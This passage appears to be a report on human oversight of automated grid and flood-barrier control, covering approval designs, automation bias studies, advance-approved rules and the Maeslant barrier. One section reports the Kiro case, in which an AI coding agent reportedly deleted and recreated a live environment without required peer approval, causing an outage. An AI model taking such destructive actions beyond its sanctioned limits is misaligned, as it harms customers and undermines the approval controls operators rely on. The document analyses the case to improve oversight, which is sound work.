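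Reversing an action can be the wrong response to a surprise. If the 27 MW cut lowers the flow on our line by 8 MW instead of 13.5, undoing the cut makes the overload worse, and the dispatcher should probably cut more. Reversal makes more sense if the cut has unexpectedly overloaded another line. Even then, the earlier state may no longer be safe, so the software should check the reversal like any other action. The software also needs a limit on repeated reversals, or it may keep switching back and forth as AWS's load balancers did.

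### When several controllers act at once

Suppose two controllers propose different actions, each of which would add 3 MW to the same neighbouring line. That line is carrying 66 MW and has a limit of 70 MW. Each action passes its own test because it would bring the line to only 69 MW, but together they would bring it to 72 MW, which is over the limit.

Rechecking may not catch this conflict, because if both orders go out within the same 45 seconds, neither has changed the meter readings yet. The controllers need a shared list of pending orders, so that the first order reserves 3 MW of the available 4 MW and the second fails its test. Otherwise the grid operator has to divide the 4 MW between the controllers in advance, which leaves some of it unused when only one needs to act.

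*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), describes a related problem in RAND's grid simulations, which became less stable as more operators used AI. In the model, generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply consumers, choose how much to take. The grid's score is the benefit of the power minus the cost of producing it, with a large penalty if supply and demand don't match. The best scores are close to zero.

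At each turn, the simulation picks an operator at random to change its setting. The operator usually chooses a good option but sometimes a bad one. Tapia and colleagues gave some operators one of four advantages to represent AI:

- They could consider every possible setting, while the others could consider only settings close to their current one.
- They got more turns.
- They lost communications half as often.
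- They chose the best option more reliably.

Between one and twelve operators of each type had the advantage, and each combination ran 50 times for 1,000 turns. Only the wider choice of settings caused a decline. With three AI operators of each type, the score rose close to zero and was fairly stable. With more operators it rose faster, but more runs then drifted towards about −4.5 million. None of the paper's baseline runs that settled at that level recovered.

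The working paper suggests a simpler mechanism than the unexpected moves that RAND's article gave as a partial cause. An operator with every setting available occasionally made a mistake so large that the next operator often couldn't offset it. Operators limited to small changes helped keep the grid stable because their mistakes were small enough for others to correct.

When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI operators to small changes too, the drift stopped. The score settled at about −970,000, much better than −4.5 million but far worse than the roughly −15,000 the grid reached with only a few AI operators. They suggest a somewhat looser limit might do better.

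The model can't show how likely this is on a real grid because it has no line overloads or cascading failures, uses only one decision algorithm, and includes random bad choices by design. The main experiments changed one ability at a time, so they don't show what happens when AI operators have more options and make fewer mistakes. The result is better evidence for limiting the size of each change than for keeping AI off the grid.

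A limit set for one controller may be too loose when many act at once. Ten controllers that may each curtail 30 MW can together curtail 300 MW, even if every order passes its own test. The grid operator should therefore limit the total curtailment and test combinations of actions, including the case where several controllers respond to the same event.

### Actions that can't be undone

Engineers can often reverse a command without reversing its effects. Closing a dam's gates stops the release but doesn't bring back the water. Engineers can reclose a breaker quickly, but any other lines that disconnected because it opened stay out of service. When ShakeAlert reported an earthquake that hadn't happened, deleting it from a website couldn't recall the phone alerts.

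Automatic reversal doesn't help in such cases, so the checks have to come before the action. Small steps still help if the action can be divided. A reservoir operator who releases water for one hour and then looks at a new forecast risks only an hour's water. Curtailing a wind farm is easier to correct because the farm can return to full output, although it loses the energy it would have produced in the meantime.

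Engineers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying its last part. AWS's clean-up process could have marked old plans for deletion, waited a day, and then erased only those that no DNS entry was using. When an action has several parts, the irreversible one should come last, with a recheck immediately before it.

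## When should a person approve the action, and how well does approval work?

The 27 MW cut has passed its simulation, and software can recheck the conditions just before sending the order, but somebody still has to decide whether to send it. Asking a person to approve the order makes most sense when that person may know something the software doesn't and has time to use it, and when a mistake would be hard to undo.

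Approval is a weaker check than it looks. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time when software suggested a wrong one.

### Who approves, and what silence means

An approval rule has to cover the case where nobody answers, because dispatchers are often busiest when the software most needs a decision.

| Form of approval | What it adds | If nobody answers |
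|---|---|---|
| One operator | One person's knowledge and judgement | The software doesn't act, so a needed action may come too late |
| Two people | A second chance to notice a mistake | The software doesn't act, even if one of them has agreed |
| A reviewer with separate information | A check on the evidence itself | The software doesn't act, unless the rule lets the operator go ahead alone |
| A timed veto | A chance to stop the action | The software acts, even if nobody saw the message |

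Software that restores power after a fault on a local grid often lets the power company choose whether an operator must start the switching. In Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Timeline*, switching starts after about 25 seconds in automatic mode, but in manual mode it starts only when an operator initiates it.

Requiring two people to approve an order is the same as two-out-of-two voting. Suppose each approver lets through 20% of bad orders and answers in time 95% of the time. If they judge independently, they let through only 4% of the bad orders they both review, but both answer in time only about 90% of the time. Their judgments may not be independent, because someone who sees a colleague's signature has less reason to look hard. If the second approver lets through half of the bad orders that the first let through, the rate rises to 10%. The second approver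 should therefore decide before seeing the first one's answer.

Two dispatchers who look at the same screen rely on the same data, including any errors in it. A reviewer at farm A with a separately calibrated meter could notice a mistake that neither dispatcher can see. If that reviewer doesn't answer the phone, the dispatcher still has the other evidence, so the company should decide beforehand which actions the dispatcher may take without the reviewer.

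A timed veto suits actions where acting unnecessarily does much less harm than failing to act when needed. The software could announce a wind power curtailment at 2:05 and send the order at 2:12 unless the dispatcher objects, since a mistake would only waste some wind power. An order to delete data should go out only if a person approves it.

Silence may also mean that the dispatcher is on another call or that the screen has frozen. The software can request an acknowledgement, which takes less time than a decision. If none arrives, it can alert someone else before the veto period ends.

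### What an approver needs to see

A dispatcher who sees only "Curtail 27 MW: approve or refuse?" has almost no information on which to base a decision. For our line, a useful screen would show the following.

| Information | On our line |
|---|---|
| The evidence | 62 MW at 2:00, which farm A's own meter supports, and two forecasts near 78 MW for 2:20 |
| The predicted effect | 64.5 MW at 2:20, or 100.8 MW if the neighbouring line then fails, against a limit of 101 MW |
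| The alternatives | A larger cut, a battery if one has room, or doing nothing |
| The cost of waiting | An order that leaves after 2:19:15 takes effect too late |
| The way back | The wind farm can return to full output, but the lost energy is gone |

The screen should show the margins. If it reports only "N-1 test passed", the dispatcher can't see that our order passes by 0.2 MW. A dispatcher who sees 100.8 MW next to the 101 MW limit will probably ask for a larger cut.

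How much of this a person can use depends on the time left. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) studied this at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, with Delft University of Technology in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. They asked operators to think aloud in two control-room sessions. As an overload approaches, the forecast gets more certain but the operator has less time.

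They propose a different kind of help for each stage. A day ahead, the software would make plans for several weather forecasts, and the operator would have it test each plan against the other forecasts. On the day itself, the operator and the software would build a series of measures to adopt as conditions tighten. In real time, the operator would limit the search, for example to one region and under five minutes of calculation, then choose a single plan. Our dispatcher is at this last stage, so one or two alternatives are enough.

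Adding an explanation to the recommendation doesn't necessarily help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than working it out alone. A dispatcher can compare 100.8 with 101, or one meter with another, in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the cut is safe takes longer to check and may be more persuasive than its reasoning justifies.

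### The case for asking a person

The best argument for approval is that the software can use only the data sources someone has connected to it. A dispatcher may also know that a crew is working at the second wind farm, or that a neighbouring operator has just phoned about an outage that isn't in the grid model. The argument gets weaker as companies give the software more information, but some news still reaches the control room by phone first.

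Accountability is another reason to require approval, because a named person who can refuse has a motive to check and can explain the decision afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But accountability requires a real choice. A dispatcher who has only ten seconds and a single button can be blamed for the action but can do little to check it.

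Supporters of approval also argue that it keeps operators in practice for when the automation fails. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) describe how operators in highly automated plants spend long periods only monitoring, then suddenly have to act. Approving finished plans probably does little about this problem, because reading a plan takes different skills from making one. In their simulator, people with AI support opened fewer written procedures during the simplest fault, which saved time but also gave them less practice.

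### What approval costs

Waiting for a person's approval can delay an action by several minutes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 occasions in 2013 and 2014 when software at five US utilities located a fault and rerouted power around it. Some of these systems acted automatically, usually in less than a minute, while others waited for an operator to validate the plan, which could take five minutes or more.

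| | Fully automatic | Operator validates |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in customers interrupted | 55% | 35% |
| Reduction in total minutes without power | 53% | 47% |

The percentages compare each outage with an estimate of what would have happened without the software. The 20-point gap in the first row exaggerates the harm from waiting, because the industry counts only interruptions of five minutes or longer. If validation takes six minutes instead of four, the outage counts as an interruption for everyone affected. The six-point gap in total minutes is a fairer measure, but it comes from different utilities with different grids, not from a trial, and it doesn't measure how many mistakes the operators prevented.

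Delays in approval can be worse than usual when one event triggers many requests at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before going on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

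A control room could easily have the same problem. If a dispatcher needs two minutes to check an order and a storm produces 20 orders with a 19-minute deadline, 11 of them will be left undecided. The software can help by sorting orders by deadline and grouping those with the same cause. A second dispatcher would double the number of decisions, unless both must approve every order.

Approval can also become routine. If 99 of every 100 orders are good, a dispatcher who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time. Even people who distrust a system don't always check its output. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 software developers, of whom 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey relied on developers' own reports, and the company behind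 it sells a code-checking tool.

A company can estimate whether approval does more good than harm. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 orders are bad, and the approver stops six of them but also refuses or delays 3% of the good ones, or about 30. Approval then refuses or delays five good orders for every bad one it stops. That is worthwhile if a bad order would wipe out a customer database, but not if the orders restore power to a few streets and an operator can quickly reverse them.

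The figure of six out of ten is the hardest to estimate, since it depends on how often people notice bad advice.

### Do approvers catch bad advice?

Koster and colleagues, whose research is closest to our dispatcher, produced designs for a screen but have not yet measured how well people decide with it. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis behind that work, evaluated the final design by asking experts for feedback, which measures opinion.

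Both belong to a wider effort around AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. In another of its studies, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests ways to prevent overloads and shows evidence for and against each one. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part. They scored 90 out of 100 on 11 small tasks, and their trust in AI was 69.2. Three of them also rated the tool's usability at 91.7 and its workload at zero, but the researchers had picked two of the three because they did so well on the tasks.

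The task scores measure only how well people operated the tool. As Viebahn and colleagues point out, the AI never offered a poor solution, so nobody had a chance to accept or reject one. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report to September 2025, lists 12 test scenarios, 62 performance indicators and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project has also released a grid assistant, AINETUS, as open source. Other grid companies could use it to test whether operators reject poor solutions.

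Amazu and colleagues measured what people did when running a simulated formaldehyde plant. They tested 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87. One group had ordinary alarms, a second had alarms that software had filtered by importance, a third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these plus an AI that detected faults early and recommended steps.

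On the two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group without it. The third fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. On this fault, the AI group differed significantly only in acknowledging more alarms. Filtering the alarms seems to have helped more, since it reduced errors during the flood (p = 0.034). But that was one of about 30 comparisons between the groups with and without filtering, and one or two would reach that level by chance. The faults were in the plant, not in the AI's advice, so even this experiment doesn't show whether operators would catch a bad recommendation.

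#### When the advice is wrong

Researchers have studied that question for decades, mostly outside control rooms. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review brought together work from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their conclusion that over-reliance is largely a problem of attention, with people skipping their own checks when they have too much else to do. They then either follow bad advice or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Asking for approval can only help with bad advice, since software that misses an overload never proposes an action to approve.

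*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
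| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group lost more than a third of its accuracy. A real product would hopefully be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but people might not be more careful with it, because they have more reason to stop checking a tool that has been right for months.

Other results are less alarming. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field, as did three others that found only weak effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less likely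 than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. Their odds were about 61% lower after adjusting for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 81%.

Dispatchers will probably do better than online workers because they are experts with a lot at stake, but the radiologists were experts too. Until someone tests how well dispatchers catch bad recommendations, it seems wise to assume they would miss a substantial share. Time pressure makes that share harder to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites some experiments in which hurried people relied on automation more and others in which they relied on it less.

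Two changes to the procedure look worth trying. The first is to have the dispatcher decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely less when they have to do this. Our dispatcher could take a minute to note which wind farm to turn down and by roughly how much, and then compare. The second is to make correcting an order as easy as accepting it. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. If approving an order takes one click and changing 27 MW to 30 MW requires a form, more dispatchers will approve the order unchanged.

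The company can measure how well its approvers catch bad orders by mixing some into simulator training and counting how many they stop. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But being aware of the bias may not be enough to avoid it.

### An agent that didn't need to ask: Kiro, December 2025

Human approval can prevent a harmful action only if the software must wait for it. In December 2025, an AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services was apparently able to act without waiting for approval.

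Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells to software developers and also uses itself. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the changes had not needed the second person's approval that the company would normally require. It also reported a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

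Amazon called the report inaccurate and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. By its account, the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. It later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted an environment.

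The two accounts disagree about what to blame but are compatible on how approval worked. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it may take. The approval step was therefore a setting in the agent, and the access controls behind it didn't stop the change.

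An agent's permissions therefore have to enforce approval, so that it doesn't depend on the agent asking. If the agent's account can delete an environment, one wrong setting is enough for the agent to do so without asking. Removing that permission makes the deletion fail even if the agent attempts it.

On our line, the forecasting software's account could read meters and prepare orders but not send them. The control system would accept an order only with an approval from the dispatcher's separate account. Each approval should cover one specific order, such as 27 MW at the second wind farm until 2:12, so that the software can't change the amount or reuse the approval. Neither account should be able to change its own permissions. Engineers can check that a test system rejects an unapproved order.

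Permissions don't ensure that the approver makes the right decision. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Amazon attributed another incident, this time in its retail business, to an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have, which is a reason to limit the size of approved actions too.

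Accounts also differ on what Amazon changed in response. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had introduced no new approval requirements. Under such a rule, the senior engineer would need to check the source of the advice, because a second person reading the same outdated wiki would add very little.

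### Being able to stop the system, and being able to work without it

A dispatcher's power to refuse an order or switch off the software doesn't guarantee that the control room can manage the grid afterwards. An opinion piece in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, makes this point and warns that switching off an AI may remove something operators have come to depend on.

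In two earlier cases, people had control but lacked the information or tools to use it well. At Taum Sauk, the operator stopped the second pump by hand, but was watching a level reading about four feet too low. During the DynamoDB outage, engineers could switch off the DNS automation, but many of their repair tools depended on part of it.

Without the software, the dispatcher for our line has to read the meters directly, estimate the overload and phone the wind farm. This requires a recent list of limits and factors that doesn't depend on the failed system. The arithmetic for a single cut is simple, but finding a good option among dozens of wind farms takes practice.

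The Mail & Guardian piece recommends that control rooms sometimes run with part of the AI unavailable, to learn which decisions get slower, which need extra approval and which have to stop. It also suggests a harder exercise in which conditions worsen in stages. One data source becomes unreliable, communications slow down and sensors give conflicting readings. Finally, the organisers tell the operators that the AI is still running but that they can no longer rely on it. This last stage is probably the most useful, because a faulty system that still produces plausible orders is harder to notice than one that has crashed.

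The exercise should include returning control to the software. Repairing a broken data feed doesn't show that the forecasts are good again, so the software shouldn't regain control automatically. Dispatchers could first compare its recommendations with their own for a few hours.

Drills also show whether the manual method is fast enough. If dispatchers need 25 minutes to plan a cut by hand and take over at 2:00, they can't act by 2:19, as the software would have. The company would then have to run the line further below its limit whenever the software is out of service, or train dispatchers until they can plan a cut in time.

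## What can be approved in advance when there is no time to ask?

Suppose the neighbouring line fails at 2:02, before anyone has reduced a wind farm's output. About 36 MW moves to our line, which now carries almost 100 MW. If the line can carry that much for one minute and a curtailment needs 45 seconds to take effect, the dispatcher has 15 seconds to notice the problem, choose a wind farm and send the order.

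Nobody can ask for approval in 15 seconds, so the company can only approve actions in advance by deciding what the software may do. A dispatcher who approves a 27 MW cut judges one act in one known situation, while someone who approves a rule has to think about every situation in which it might apply. However, the person approving the rule has weeks to do this and can use simulations and outside reviewers.

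### What the rule has to fix

For our line, a rule might look like this.

| What the rule fixes | On our line |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The neighbouring line is out of service and both meters on our line read above 81 MW, its long-term rating |
| Permitted actions | Two orders of 20 MW each to the second wind farm, and nothing else |
| Arming | The shift supervisor switches the rule on. Any dispatcher may switch it off, and the screen shows that it is off |
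| Missing data | If one line meter fails, the software uses the other and the wind farms' own meters. If both fail, it doesn't act, and it alerts the dispatcher |
| Testing | A simulated line failure every month and a real 5 MW cut every year |
| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if anyone changes the grid, the meters or the software |

A rule can act only when it is armed, but a rule that is always armed can misfire on days when nobody needs it. Suppose ours misfires on one armed day in 1,000, and the line is heavily loaded on only 40 days a year. The rule would misfire about once every three years if it were always armed, but only once every 25 years if staff armed it just on those 40 days. However, if staff forget one time in 20, the line has no protection on two of those days a year. Software could arm the rule automatically when the flow is high, so that nobody has to remember, but this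 adds another measurement that can fail.

The people on shift probably shouldn't be able to change the rule's trigger on their own. That is a bigger power than switching the rule off, because a dispatcher who disarms the rule knows the line is unprotected, but if someone moves the trigger from 81 to 91 MW, the rule still looks armed.

Software needs an explicit instruction for missing data, because it will do something even without one. If it treats a dead meter as zero, it will miss a real overload. It can act, make no change or use a substitute reading, and the right choice depends on which mistake is worse. Stopping a train after its signal is lost is usually right. An unnecessary cut in wind power on our line also does little harm, but a communications failure could affect many lines at once, and cutting wind power on all of them could cause a shortage. Making no change is safer in that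 case, provided that the dispatcher then lowers the flow.

A fault can produce wrong readings instead of gaps in the data. A frozen meter keeps showing 62 MW, for example, and a communications fault produced false readings in ShakeAlert's false earthquake alert. The rule should therefore reject readings that are too old or physically implausible, and limit how long the software may rely on substitute values.

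### The Maeslant barrier

Rotterdam relies on advance approval for protection against the sea. The Maeslant barrier has two gates, each 210 metres wide, which normally lie in docks beside the shipping channel. In a storm they float out, fill with water and sink to the bottom. *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peaked Storms and Their Effect on the Performance* (2024) reports that more than 1.5 million people are behind the barrier.

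The Maeslant Barrier closes when the predicted water level is more than 3.00 metres near Rotterdam or 2.90 metres near Dordrecht, according to Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it (*Maeslant Barrier*). Both figures are heights above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to average sea level. The barrier needs no human command to close.

A computer system called BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system", makes the decision. It combines weather forecasts, measured water levels and the flow of the rivers in a simulation. CGI, the company that built it, says BOS recalculates the expected levels every ten minutes. The sequence is roughly as follows:

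1. At a level of 2.60 metres in Rotterdam, BOS calls in the operational team, according to H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a Dutch water magazine's report from the control room.
2. If it predicts more than 3.00 metres, BOS starts the closing procedure and estimates when the gates must move.
3. When the Rhine is at a moderate level, the gates close once the water at the barrier passes 2.00 metres. If the Rhine is carrying more than 6,000 cubic metres a second at the German border, they close earlier, at low water.
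4. BOS sends one command at a time to a separate control system, which carries it out and reports back before BOS sends the next.
5. The barrier reopens when the water levels on both sides are equal again.

The rule about the Rhine is there because a closed barrier also holds back the river. *Storm Surge Clusters* treats the area behind it as a basin of 152 square kilometres:

rise in level per hour = river flow per hour / area of the basin

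The water behind the closed barrier rises 6 centimetres an hour when the river flows at 2,500 cubic metres a second, about its average, and 14 centimetres an hour at 6,000. Keeping the barrier closed for too long can therefore cause a flood, besides stopping ships. Closing it at low water leaves more room for the river water.

In 2007 the computer had advance approval to act, but nearly 20 people in three teams watched it work and could veto its actions by switching to manual control.

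#### Why no person gives the order

The designers automated the decision to remove human error, not for lack of time. BOS usually has hours, and in 2023 it called the team 19 hours before the gates moved.

Their worry is understandable. The sea reaches 3.00 metres about once in ten years, so most people on duty would never have made the decision before. They would also know that closing stops traffic to one of the world's busiest ports, which is a reason to wait for one more forecast. People can settle that trade-off more calmly in advance. But because the sea so rarely gets that high, the software has also made very few of these decisions.

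### The closure of 21 December 2023

The rule first operated at its normal level during Storm Pia. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the Dutch water authority's report on the storm, gives these times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1:00 am | BOS pages the team |
| About 3:00 am | The team is in place, with closure expected at 8:10 pm |
| 12:10 pm | The port receives an advance warning |
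| 4:30 pm | The port receives a request to stop shipping, with two hours to do it |
| 6:30 pm | The signals for ships turn red |
| 8:10 pm | The gates float out |
| About 9:30 pm | Both gates rest on the bottom |
| About 4:00 am | The gates are afloat again |
| Shortly before 5:00 am | Ships can pass |

BOS set the time for moving the gates about 17 hours in advance, and they moved at that time. The team was to step in if BOS stopped working or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but the team didn't have to.

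The forecast for Rotterdam looked poor at first. These are the authority's final forecasts, which people issued separately from BOS, and the highest levels that followed.

| Place | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hook of Holland, on the sea side | 3.10 m | 3.13 m |
| Rotterdam, behind the barrier | 3.00 m | 2.44 m |
| Dordrecht, behind the barrier | 2.40 m | 1.97 m |

These do-nothing forecasts assume an open barrier, so the reading at Rotterdam can't be used to check them once the barrier has closed. The best substitute is the gauge on the sea side, which the barrier doesn't shield. The forecast there was only 3 centimetres too low, so with the barrier open, Rotterdam would probably have reached about 3.00 metres. Our dispatcher has no substitute measurement as good as this. Zijderveld and colleagues suggest discussing whether to keep the open-barrier convention, since it can confuse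 the public.

The official forecast for Rotterdam was exactly at the threshold. At the main coastal stations, forecasts during the storm ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 too high, and the authority's standard allows errors of up to 65. A slightly different forecast could have left the barrier open. Writing "3.00 metres" into a rule settles in advance what to do about a borderline forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more certain.

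### What happened in 2007 and 2018

Accounts of the earlier closures conflict. Water News Europe's *World’s largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm* describes the 2023 closure as the first during a storm since the barrier's completion in 1997. But H2O had reported a storm closure in November 2007, when the sea reached 3.16 metres.

Official statements resolve most of this. Rijkswaterstaat, quoted in Blik op Nieuws' *Maeslantkering sluit vanwege hoge waterstand vanuit zee*, said the barrier also closed during storms in 2007 and 2018, but with the closing level temporarily lowered so that staff could test the systems. According to the storm report, the 2023 closure was the first automatic one at the normal level.

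| Closure | Closing level | Who gave the commands |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2007 | Temporarily lowered | BOS, while staff watched |
| 3 January 2018 | Temporarily lowered | Not clear from the official statements |
| 21 December 2023 | Normal, 3.00 m | BOS, while staff watched |

Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2019), a letter to parliament, confirms the date and storm conditions of the 2018 closure but not whether it was automatic or manual. It separately lists a planned manual closure in 2016.

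Lowering the trigger for a season is a clever way to test the whole system in a real storm where a failure would do less damage. The test depends on someone restoring the normal level afterwards.

### Checking the software with mathematics

BOS has the highest of the four safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail. Ordinary testing can't cover every order in which messages, faults and rising water might occur, so the developers of BOS also used formal methods, which describe software mathematically.

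The developers wrote down what BOS should do, and the data it needed, in a notation called Z. They used a language called Promela to describe how its parts exchange messages. A program called SPIN then searched the possible sequences of events in that description for any that broke a requirement. For example, the control system might finish moving a gate but its report get lost, leaving BOS waiting forever. SPIN can find that combination, which a tester might never try, if the model includes lost messages. The developers concentrated on crucial parts of the design, especially the links to outside systems.

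Researchers are now applying newer tools to the barrier. Beers (2025) used the language mCRL2 to study how far engineers can model and verify the control system that carries out BOS's commands. The work is part of a European project on storm barriers, and Interreg North Sea (2026) distinguishes two approaches for that project. In formal verification, engineers model the controller and check whether the model has a required property. In synthesis-based engineering, they model the equipment and the requirements, and software constructs a controller that meets those requirements.

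Either way, the proof covers only the model and the requirements that somebody wrote down. It can show that BOS orders a closure whenever its predicted level is above 3.00 metres, but not that the prediction is right or that a gate will move.

### How likely is the barrier to fail?

Dutch law limits the chance that the Maeslant barrier fails to close when needed, as Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) explains. The limit is 1 in 100 for each required closure. If the water reaches the closing level of 3.00 metres once in ten years, a barrier that just meets the limit would fail to close about once in 1,000 years.

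If the storm surge barrier failed to close, it wouldn't always cause a flood, because the water would still have to reach the critical level for the dikes behind it, which *Storm Surge Clusters* puts at 3.60 metres. *Storm surge barrier performance* ranks a failure to close during a once-in-100-years storm as the most important cause of extreme water levels in Rotterdam. If the barrier has a 1% chance of failing, the yearly probability of such a storm and a failure together is about 1 in 10,000.

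Nobody can confirm the 1% failure rate by counting closures. That would take 299 closures without a failure for 95% confidence, by the same formula used for clean audit cases. Thirty yearly tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Rijkswaterstaat therefore calculates the chance of failure with a model of what could go wrong, and uses the results to decide what to inspect and replace.

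The calculated chance of failure has often been too high, or too hard to establish. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Duits, 2006) reports that the barrier did not achieve its original failure probability, and recalculates the water levels behind it using a probability of 1 in 100. Engineers renovated the control system between 2009 and 2012, but in 2014 it turned out that they couldn't adequately demonstrate its reliability. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, Rijkswaterstaat responded with extra precautions, test closures and a yearly review by independent experts. In 2024 technical defects again left the barrier below its required performance, and Rijkswaterstaat fixed the urgent ones before a successful test that September.

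EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* reported that two of the country's six storm barriers, which it didn't name, did not meet their legal requirements in 2025. Harold van Waveren, a senior adviser at Rijkswaterstaat, told the programme that the biggest risk was in the software, but that staff could ignore it and close a barrier by hand. The decision to close was automated to avoid human error, but people and software fail for different reasons, so using both can work better than using either alone, as long as the staff practise.

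The law sets no limit on the chance that a barrier fails to open, and Rijkswaterstaat recommends adding measurable requirements where such a failure matters.

#### When to replace software that works

If an approval lapses when the software changes, engineers have a reason not to change it. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that a government review board strongly criticised a plan to replace the software for the nearby Hartel barrier and the machinery that moves the Maeslant gates. The board said the existing software worked perfectly and that replacing it created unnecessary risk. Rijkswaterstaat stopped the tender and decided to replace only the hardware.

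Keeping old software has risks too. The Maeslant barrier's main control system reaches the end of its technical life in 2030, and Rijkswaterstaat says it doesn't meet current legal requirements for machine safety and cybersecurity. It is also so hard to maintain that staff leave improvements undone. The agency began a second consultation with suppliers in November 2025 and plans to make bidders demonstrate that their promised failure probability is achievable. Asking for this evidence first seems sensible, since the 2012 renovation showed how hard it is to establish reliability afterwards.

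### Remedial action schemes

Power grids have many rules like the one for our line. A remedial action scheme detects conditions that engineers have defined beforehand and responds automatically, for example by disconnecting generators after the loss of a major line. The North American standard for these schemes is PRC-012-2, from the reliability organisation NERC. It requires several checks:

- Before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service, its owner must send the design to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid in that region. The coordinator normally has four months to review it, and the owner must resolve any reliability problems to get approval. The review covers how and when the scheme is armed.
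- At least every five years, grid planners must check that the scheme still does its job and doesn't interfere with other automatic systems.
- Owners must take part in a test of the whole scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if its failure could have only a limited impact.
- After the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner normally has 120 days to analyse what happened.

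The standard also sets two requirements for single-component failures, which don't apply to limited-impact schemes. If one faulty component makes the scheme act unnecessarily, the grid must stay stable and within its limits. If one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the standard requires for that event.

Our rule would pass the test for false action if an unnecessary 40 MW cut overloaded nothing. But it would fail the test for missed action, because it relies on a single signal to show that the neighbouring line is out of service, and the software would not act if that signal were lost. Adding a second signal and letting the software act on either one would fix this but cause more false actions. The company can accept those only if the cut is harmless.

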